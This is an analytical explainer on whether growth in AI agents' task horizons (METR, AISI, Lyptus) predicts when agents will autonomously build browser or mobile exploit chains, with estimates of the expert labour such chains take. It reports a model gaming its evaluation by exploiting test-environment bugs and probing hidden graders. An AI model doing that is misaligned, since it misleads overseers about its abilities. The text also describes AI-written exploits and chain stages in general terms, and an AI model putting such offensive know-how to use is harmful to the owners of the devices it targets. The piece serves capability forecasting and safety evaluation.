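# Does growth in AI task horizons predict when agents will build exploit chains on their own?

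## What are a task horizon and an exploit chain?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. A task horizon measures how hard a job the agent can finish by how long that job would take a skilled person. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access or run code without authorisation. An exploit chain combines several exploits, each providing the access the next one needs, until the attacker controls the phone or computer.

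Task horizons have been doubling every few months, while common estimates put a browser or phone chain at weeks of expert work or longer. One could estimate when agents will build chains on their own by extending the trend until it reaches that length. Whether that estimate is sound depends on what a task horizon measures and what kind of work building a chain involves.

### How METR measures a horizon

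METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

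The researchers first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead, mostly because they lacked human attempts.

Then they ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task, inside a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). They marked every run as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each agent, relating its success to the logarithm of human time:

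$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes people, and $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes it. Fitting the model gives $H$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $H$, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so $H$ is the 50% horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

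The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, $H \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Its predicted success would be 77% on a one-hour task and 12% on a 40-hour task.

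That 12% matters for exploits because an attacker may need only one success and can often try again. But the curve averages over many tasks, so the agent's chance of success on each attempt at a particular 40-hour task may be higher or lower than 12%. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repeated attempts help.

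The horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at the stated success rate, not the length of time an agent runs, as METR (2026) explained in a note on common misreadings. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent that ran for a week has therefore not shown a one-week horizon, and an exploit that took an agent two hours may take a person far longer.

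A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR times professionals who are new to each task, as a new hire or freelance contractor would be. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the contractors' times better predicted what agents could do. Estimates for exploit chains come from specialists who already know the target well. If a similar gap exists in exploit development, which METR's experiment did not test, a specialist's week would equal several weeks on METR's scale.

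Horizons also differ by field. According to METR's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen than for software and research tasks, so a general software horizon may not apply to exploits. The scale also does not yet extend to tasks that take people weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even with its larger task set.

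The hardest part of the definition to apply to exploit chains is what counts as one task. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Under this definition, an exploit chain that takes a specialist six weeks might be one six-week task or a series of much shorter ones.

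### From one flaw to a controlled device

A software flaw may let an attacker write only a few bytes past the end of a block of memory, which by itself usually just crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities, describes exploitation as progressing from that small initial effect to increasingly powerful abilities, which security researchers call primitives. A typical primitive is the ability to read or write memory of the attacker's choice.

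A single flaw in a modern browser seldom gives an attacker full access, because the designers planned for one part to be compromised. Chromium's *Sandbox*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, tells developers to assume that code in the restricted process is malicious. Chrome handles web pages in separate processes, called renderers, and the operating system denies them access to nearly everything. A privileged browser process opens files and other resources for them, but only where policy allows. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that a renderer can also be restricted to a single website's data. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar design in Firefox, which runs web content in a process with few privileges.

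An attacker who runs their own code inside a page process therefore gains only limited access. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists what should remain out of reach, including other sites' cookies and passwords, and the microphone unless the user agrees. The protection has gaps, particularly on Android, where limited memory and computing power mean that only some sites get their own process.

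In general terms, then, a full browser chain runs through these stages:

1. **A flaw in the page process.** A malicious page triggers a bug in the code that handles web content. Often the bug is in the JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs inside web pages. Chrome's engine is V8, and the developers of V8 report that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a page process. Flaws in V8 accounted for 60% of them.
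2. **Primitives.** The attacker turns the bug into a dependable way to read and write memory.
3. **Code execution in the page process.** With those primitives the attacker makes the process run instructions of their choosing.
4. **Escape from the process sandbox.** The attacker needs another flaw, in something the page process can still reach: the privileged browser process, the graphics software or the operating system itself.
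5. **Control of the operating system.** A further flaw may be necessary to raise the attacker's rights to those of the system.

The number of flaws in a chain varies with the target and the attacker's goal. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of attacks seen in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found several chains with three or more. One Android chain combined flaws in Chrome's page process, a graphics library and a graphics driver. Other attackers used fewer flaws, sometimes just one, by settling for more limited access within a single app or service. Stages can also merge, as in an Android escape that led straight from the page process into a service with system-level rights. The work needed to build "a mobile exploit" may therefore vary widely, and an estimate of that work is of little use unless it specifies the access the exploit was meant to achieve.

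### Two barriers called "sandbox"

The process sandbox is the set of restrictions on the page process. Chrome has another barrier inside that process, the V8 heap sandbox. Confusing the two makes reported AI-written "browser exploits" seem more serious than they are.

V8 keeps JavaScript objects in a part of memory called the heap, and bugs in the engine nearly always corrupt memory there. Objects used to hold raw memory addresses, so an attacker who corrupted an address could reach any memory in the process. V8 now stores either a distance from the start of a reserved region or an entry number in a protected table. A corrupted distance can only point inside the region, and a corrupted entry number can only lead to something in the table. V8's developers assume that an attacker can change anything inside the region, and they try to stop the damage from spreading to the rest of the process.

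An attacker needs an additional flaw to escape the heap sandbox and corrupt the rest of the page process, which the operating system still confines. *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, by the sandbox's designer, saelo (2024), therefore describes a typical V8-based Chrome exploit chain as using three flaws: one in V8, one in the heap sandbox and one in Chrome's process sandbox.

An extra link in an exploit chain may be easier than the others. When Google added the heap sandbox to Chrome's bug-bounty programme in 2024, V8's developers noted that nearly all the holes found in the sandbox so far were simple memory errors, which are much easier to prevent by ordinary means than the subtle logic bugs typical of V8 itself. However, they had seen few cases at the time.

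Many tests of AI agents stop at the heap sandbox or before it. Wang and colleagues run V8 as a standalone program, outside the browser, and switch the heap sandbox on or off. Succeeding with the sandbox on is difficult, but it doesn't require an agent to break out of a browser's page process. *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research* (Oh, 2026) discusses an exploit that Anthropic's model wrote for Firefox's JavaScript engine. That exploit also ran against a stripped-down version of the engine, outside the browser. Such results cover at most the first three stages on the list above.

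### Finding, exploiting and joining

To build a working chain, someone must find suitable flaws, write an exploit for each, and join the exploits so that they all work in sequence on the same device. An agent can be good at one of these steps and poor at another, and most published tests measure only one.

Wang and colleagues, for example, test exploitation. They give the agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and they count a success only if the agent used that flaw. Agents sometimes exploited a different flaw, so the test does not fully separate finding flaws from exploiting them. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) likewise had agents write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter much smaller than V8. The agents produced more than 40 exploits under varying defences and goals,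 all from the same flaw.

The flaw in Heelan's experiment was a zero-day, meaning one that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is a flaw that somebody has already disclosed or patched. Google's review uses a slightly different definition, counting a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. Neither term specifies who found the flaw, so "an AI exploited a zero-day" can mean that the agent discovered the flaw or that a person told the agent about it.

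Building a chain from N-days takes less work than building one entirely from zero-days. Much of the work of finding an N-day is already done when it is disclosed, and the patch often shows where the flaw was. The agent still has to write the exploits and join them, and the chain works only on devices that haven't been updated. For a chain made entirely of zero-days, the agent also has to discover a new flaw for every link. An agent could plausibly build an N-day chain well before a zero-day chain, so any forecast has to specify which kind it covers.

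The dispute over METR's trend is mostly about how these jobs fit together. One view is that exploit work yields checkpoints, intermediate results that an agent can test, save and build on, so an agent with a horizon of hours could assemble a chain that takes a person weeks. Heelan leans this way, calling exploit development ideal for automated search because an agent can try things and check the outcome without human help. The other view is that the stages depend on one another so closely that the agent needs a horizon near the length of the whole job. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, an account of its iPhone defences, lends this view some support by describing fragile chains in which one broken step often forces attackers to start again with new bugs.

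## How long a task can agents complete, in general and in cyber work?

The best estimates, based on a 50% success rate, are that agents could complete general software tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026 and at least 16 hours in May. For hacking tasks, the leading models of early 2026 could complete tasks of about 3 hours, or about 10 hours when allowed to read and write more text. All of these figures depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. The strongest models have also completed most of the long tasks in the tests, so few remain that can measure their limits.

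### The software series

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months across models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and edited 53, generally because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

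| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite (minutes, with interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose 55% and the first GPT-4's fell 35%, although the models hadn't changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

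The trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the change from 109 days to 89 reflects the choice of tasks. The human completion times for long tasks are also weakly supported, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

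The January table also needs adjusting because on 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that restrains extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to a METR note from that month. With the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's measurements become unreliable at that point because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, as the technology news site The Decoder reported.

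In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different time horizons depending on how it scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It usually scores such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but left no data for several of the long tasks.

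METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals partly by looking at the long-term trend, so that conclusion isn't an independent check on the trend. Some of the cheating was itself exploitation. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, so some of the attempts it records as failures show a skill close to exploit writing.

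### The cyber series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons for hacking tasks separately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the tasks as self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a compiled program. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, a stricter measure than METR's headline figure, and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

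In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. But the estimate fell by about 40% in three months, which suggests more uncertainty than that narrow range implies.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks, but has only two and doesn't use them to calculate horizons.

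The software engineer Sean Peters began an independent series of estimates as a hobby project. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks, which take humans from half a second to 25 hours. Nearly two thirds were short terminal commands. The others came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. Peters found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and was six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

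Peters called this a rough research note. Each model had one attempt per task and, in the contests, at most 15 or 25 tool calls. He estimated most of the human times, often with an AI model's help. He used measured times only for the hardest benchmark, based on when the first team solved each puzzle. Models had probably seen many of the public puzzles in training, and some models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

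The project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. For the follow-up, Peters and Jack Payne planned several attempts per task, time estimates from a security professional and new tasks built on real vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported the results in 2026. The study drew on 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours at a 50% success rate, with two million tokens per attempt. Open models, which anyone can download, trailed by 5.7 months, so their horizon was about half as long.

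The long-run rates in these two studies differ by a factor of two, mainly because of the oldest models. In the Lyptus results, GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of 30 seconds. Extending Peters's five-month doubling trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, far less than his shortest task takes. He also assigned GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every contest puzzle without running them. The rates since 2024 depend much less on how the oldest models are scored, so they are better to compare.

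### Why the levels differ more than the growth rates

| Series | Source of human times | Success bar | Limit per attempt | A measured horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | Timed contractors; mostly estimates from 8 hours up | 50% | Token and time limits | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours | 2.9 months since 2024 |
| AISI, cyber | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80% | 2.5M tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
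| Peters, cyber | Mostly estimates; winning teams' times for the hardest | 50% | 15 or 25 tool uses in contests | Best of mid-2025: 6 minutes | 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, cyber | Ten professionals involved | 50% | 2M tokens | GPT-5.3 Codex: 3.1 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

Some of the difference between estimates disappears when they are for the same model and success rate. METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes for 50% success on its original tasks, or 164 minutes when it ran them on different testing software. AISI's figure for the model is 16 minutes, but for 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap between horizons at the two success rates, so METR's 80% figure would be roughly 20 to 40 minutes. The gap does vary, and METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

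Horizon estimates also depend on which people are timed. Peters found horizons a tenth as long as METR's and suspected that elite contest teams were much faster than METR's contractors. He also suggested that exploitation might be harder for models because one wrong step can end an attempt with little feedback. The Lyptus results favour the first kind of explanation. Their 5.7-month trend, traced back from early 2026, gives the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of a little over an hour, ten times what Peters measured. Both studies concern hacking, so the difference must come mostly from how they measured horizons, including the tight limit on tool use. Wrong steps may still matter more in a full browser chain than in a contest puzzle.

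A slower or faster group of people changes every horizon in a series by the same factor, and this leaves the doubling time alone. Suppose a study records the time $t'$ for a task whose true length is $t$, with

$$t' = c\,t^{k}$$

A model with a true horizon $H$ then has a measured horizon of $cH^{k}$, and a true doubling time $D$ is measured as $D/k$. The constant $c$ shifts the level of the measured horizon but doesn't affect the doubling time. The measured doubling time is wrong only when $k$ differs from 1, which means the proportional timing error changes with task length. If $k$ were 0.8, a true doubling time of four months would be measured as five.

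ErnestScribbler (2026) found the same pattern in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data that accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The one bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test is the kind that makes $k$ differ from 1. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they are and real progress is faster than the trend. Peters's study probably has this bias, since he used winning teams' times only for his hardest benchmark.

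The same proportional increase in human time may also not always add the same difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

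Fithian's result helps explain the gap between Peters and METR. If contest puzzles follow a similar curve, a small difference in measured ability could separate a horizon of 6 minutes from one of 30. The result also makes the fastest growth rates look less reliable. METR put GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about six minutes, so a trend that starts with that year's models begins in the range where small gains in ability lengthen the horizon a lot. The 89-day doubling time may be so short partly because models were passing through that range.

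The similar growth rates are also weaker confirmation than they appear, because the series aren't independent. They measure many of the same models, and Peters thought the same industry-wide improvements probably drove both his trend and METR's. The tasks overlap too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that most METR tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are security contests or machine-learning exercises. It argues that AI companies train their models for this kind of work and can raise a model's horizon by improving on a few tasks.

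The doubling times described as "similar" still differ widely. AISI calculated that METR's horizons at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. METR's estimate of 89 days, or 2.9 months, is for 50% success and starts slightly earlier. Over a year, a doubling time of 2.9 months multiplies the horizon by about 17, compared with about 6 at 4.7 months and about 4 at the Lyptus study's 5.7 months. Forecasts for more than a few months ahead therefore depend on which estimate they use.

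### How a token budget moves a horizon

A token budget ends an attempt even if the agent is still making progress. Long tasks usually need more steps, so a tight budget reduces success on them first, which lowers the measured horizon.

To see how much this matters, AISI worked with Irregular, a security company that also tests AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each ran part of its own private set of cyber tasks with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. AISI's agents also used context compaction, which replaces a long working record with a summary so that a model can continue past its memory limit.

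Older models gained somewhat from a larger token budget, but those released in November 2025 gained more and could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Further gains on hard tasks therefore become expensive, but the starting cost is low. An average AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

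In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon increased from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from two million to ten million, as The Decoder reported. Each doubling of the budget therefore multiplied the horizon by about 1.7 on average. At the rate of progress the study found, newer models would take about ten months to produce the same gain.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the larger budget. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and kept the earlier successes. The failed tasks therefore got a second attempt as well as more tokens. Agents succeed only some of the time on many tasks, so a few of the new successes would probably have come from a second attempt at the old budget. A fresh run of every task with ten million tokens would separate the two effects.

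AISI keeps its token cap low so that it can compare models from different years. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. But recent models benefit most from additional tokens, so a fixed cap may understate both the horizon and its growth rate. The Lyptus researchers drew a similar conclusion from their own result.

The capped figures are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with exploit chains. Someone who wants a working exploit has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens when 50 million cost tens of dollars. Extra tokens eventually stop helping, though. Irregular proposed judging a budget by its cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake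 or can't solve the problem. They also noted that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not help equally on all software tasks.

### Why the suites stop short of a working week

AISI's longest task takes less than a third of a working week of about 40 hours, and METR's 16-hour limit is about two-fifths of one.

To estimate where an agent's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, researchers need tasks that the agent often fails. If it completes every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 300 hours fits the results at least as well as one of 30 hours, so the data give a lower limit but almost no upper limit. This is why AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have such large upper error bars, and it is a reason to read METR's "at least 16 hours" literally. By early 2026, METR already described its expanded task suite as nearly saturated.

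Longer tasks are slow and expensive to build. To time one properly, an organisation has to pay several skilled people for a week or more each, including those who fail. Evaluators already avoid much of this expense on shorter tasks. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, and METR has few for its longest tasks too. With so few long tasks, replacing one or two could also change the result noticeably.

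METR extended its scale in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", presented new evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, described the additions as more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far beyond the original range. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Because the human times for the longer tasks are estimates, the new upper end of the scale depends more on people's judgement of how long the work takes than on timed attempts.

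Models did worse when the work called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Training is harder on tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm.

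The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. He points to OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period, and the tasks differ from METR's in more ways than their messiness, so the comparison doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong for the kind of task METR measures.

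Exploit development is closer to METR's tasks in one respect because, as Heelan noted, an agent can check its own results. But it can't quickly check whether it is searching the right part of a large program for flaws, or whether to abandon a part that seems unpromising. Naam's objection therefore applies more to an exploit chain built from flaws the agent must still find than to a single exploit for a flaw someone has already described.

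## How much expert labour does a browser or mobile chain take?

Weeks of expert work is a fair estimate for one stage of an exploit chain but too low for most whole chains. One expert would probably need four months to a year of full-time work to build a modern browser or phone chain from newly discovered flaws. These figures are rough because they come from researchers' own accounts of finished projects, whereas METR times people as they work. The accounts also differ in scope, since some cover only exploiting a flaw, while others include finding it, making the exploit reliable or joining it to the next stage.

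### Exploiting one flaw

The largest set of figures comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND. It analysed records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private team had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. For 159 of them, the records showed both when the team found the flaw and when it had a fully working exploit. The median gap was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less and 71% took a month or less, but 10% took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955.

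The 22-day median excludes the time spent finding the flaw, which people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart usually takes longer than exploiting it. It also counts calendar days, and developers sometimes set a difficult flaw aside for months. One person working full time for 22 calendar days would put in about 16 working days, or 126 hours. The study covers many kinds of software, including Windows, Linux and web applications, so its median isn't specific to browsers or phones.

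Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published more recent figures after breaking into a Pixel 9 phone. The chain combined two exploits and required no action from the phone's owner. The first exploit took over a process that decodes incoming audio messages. The second used a flaw in a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware, to control the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google Project Zero (2026) estimated that exploiting the audio flaw took eight person-weeks and a basic exploit for the driver took three weeks.

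Both stages would have taken longer if all the phone's defences had worked. The Pixel 9 lacked a restriction on the requests the audio process could make to the operating system, which the researchers thought would have added at least a person-month. The phone's protection for hiding the kernel's position in memory was also ineffective. If it had worked, they would have needed about six more weeks for the driver. Together, the two defences would have increased the exploitation time from 11 weeks to about 21.

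A follow-up chain for the Pixel 10 took far less work. For the first link, the team reused the Pixel 9 audio exploit with mostly routine changes. This link works only on phones that haven't received the patch for the audio flaw. The second link needed a different flaw because the Pixel 10 didn't have the vulnerable driver. Two researchers found one after two hours of reading another driver by the same developers, and writing the full exploit took less than a day. Google Project Zero (2026) described this flaw as exceptionally simple to exploit.

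### Building the whole chain

Researchers found the Pixel 9 flaws quickly after weeks of preparation. The team spent roughly three weeks studying the audio decoder and setting up tools to inspect it. One researcher then found the audio flaw in less than two days, during a week set aside to examine the decoder. Another found the driver flaw in less than a day, using an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to develop.

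If each of those weeks is counted as one person's work, finding the flaws took about 300 hours and exploiting them took 440, for a total of about 740 hours, or nearly 19 weeks. If both failed defences had worked, the total would have been about 1,140 hours. Both totals leave out some work, including the team's reviews of other audio decoders, which had mixed results. But much of the preparation only had to be done once, and Google Project Zero expected it to help with future research.

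A chain with fewer flaws doesn't necessarily take less work. Beer (2020), then also at Project Zero, used a single flaw to take control of nearby iPhones by radio. He worked alone for about six months, longer than on any of his previous solo exploits. Those months fell in 2020, and he had reported the flaw to Apple in November 2019, so he probably spent most of them exploiting the flaw rather than finding it. The flaw was in the kernel, so he didn't first have to escape from a less privileged process, as a browser attacker does.

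Beer's position was unusually close to that of the people METR times. He was an expert at writing exploits, but when he found the flaw he didn't know what the affected radio protocol was. METR's contractors are also skilled but new to the task. Beer warned that companies selling such attacks would start with more knowledge of the technology and have specialists for different parts of the work. They might also have development devices or leaked source code that he lacked.

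Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* is the most detailed recent account of a browser chain. In it, three security researchers describe attacking Chrome with extensive help from AI models. They used five flaws, three to run code in the page process and two to take over the graphics process. They found the first flaw in early March 2026 and the others about a month later. They had exploits for the page-process flaws within two weeks of finding them. The full chain ran on Windows in early May, and the researchers then spent a couple more weeks, on and off, raising its reliability to nearly 100%.

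This work took about three months part-time. The chain ended in the graphics process, which has more privileges than the page process but is still restricted, so full control of the computer could have required another flaw and more time. The team members directed the AI models and checked their work, so their hours don't measure how long people would need without AI. Calif estimated that leading security firms would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time effort, but nobody timed a firm doing the same job.

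Making an exploit reliable can take longer than the Chrome project suggests. In the RAND data, two exploits took two years or more because of reliability problems, and one of them worked well in the laboratory but failed in real use. These are calendar times, so the developers may have worked on the exploits only occasionally. Still, estimates that stop when an exploit first works leave out the work of making it reliable, and so does the three-week figure for a basic exploit of the Pixel 9 driver.

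### Calendar time and labour

To turn elapsed time into labour, one needs to know how many people worked and how much of their time they spent. At 40 hours a week, the labour in hours is

$$L = 40\,n\,w\,f$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $w$ is the number of weeks that passed and $f$ is the average share of a working week that each person spent on the job. For the Chrome chain, $n$ is 3 and $w$ is about 13. If the team worked half time, the project took 780 hours, but if "part-time" meant one quarter, it took 390.

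Calif's estimate of six months to a year for security firms has the same uncertainty. That is about 1,000 to 2,000 hours for one person working full time, but 3,000 to 6,000 for a team of three. Old contest results have this problem too. Before one contest, the company Vupen spent six weeks developing an attack on Chrome's process sandbox that took five minutes to run, according to ITPro's *Chrome hacked in five minutes*. Six weeks would be 240 hours for one full-time researcher but 720 for three.

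The time between a patch and the first known exploit is an even poorer measure of labour. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) collected several examples in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in Citrix's networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. The security firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

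These intervals can be much longer than the work took. Attackers may not have started on the day of the patch, and they may have kept a finished exploit secret until they had chosen targets and a way to reach them. For WannaCry, the 59 days end with the attack, so they include any time spent preparing to spread the worm. The intervals can also be shorter than the total labour if several people worked at once. Neither WannaCry nor Citrix Bleed was a browser or phone chain.

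Xiao and colleagues also wrote that normal patching schedules assume an attacker needs "expert-weeks" to turn a patch into an exploit. Their experiment timed AI models rather than people, so it doesn't independently confirm that the work takes weeks.

Anthropic reports that, in tests of its own model, expert penetration testers said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). These testers, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, were estimating the time for work they hadn't done. Their estimates suggest how difficult the work is, but METR couldn't use them as timed results.

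It also doesn't identify the exploits or give the number of weeks they would have taken, which could mean 80 hours or 400. A penetration tester may be slower than someone who writes browser exploits for a living, because testing a company's systems often requires different skills. The remark is consistent with the figures for one stage, but there is no good reason to apply it to a complete browser or phone chain.

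### How the accounts could mislead

Researchers usually publish a chain because something about it was unusual. The Pixel 10 driver flaw was remarkably simple, and Beer's exploit showed how much one person could do, so neither is a good guide to the average chain. Attackers also choose the easiest route they can find, so a finished chain can take less labour than an attack on a randomly chosen component. Google Project Zero noted that if the kernel protection had worked on the Pixel 9, the researchers might not have pursued the driver exploit. The published record would then have included easier projects but not this hard one.

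Published totals can also omit failed work. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes a contest team that reported spending three weeks on a different primitive that didn't work out. The team was escaping from a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, so the three weeks don't belong in an average for browsers. But a similar failure would add 120 hours for one person, as much as the basic exploit for the Pixel 9 driver took.

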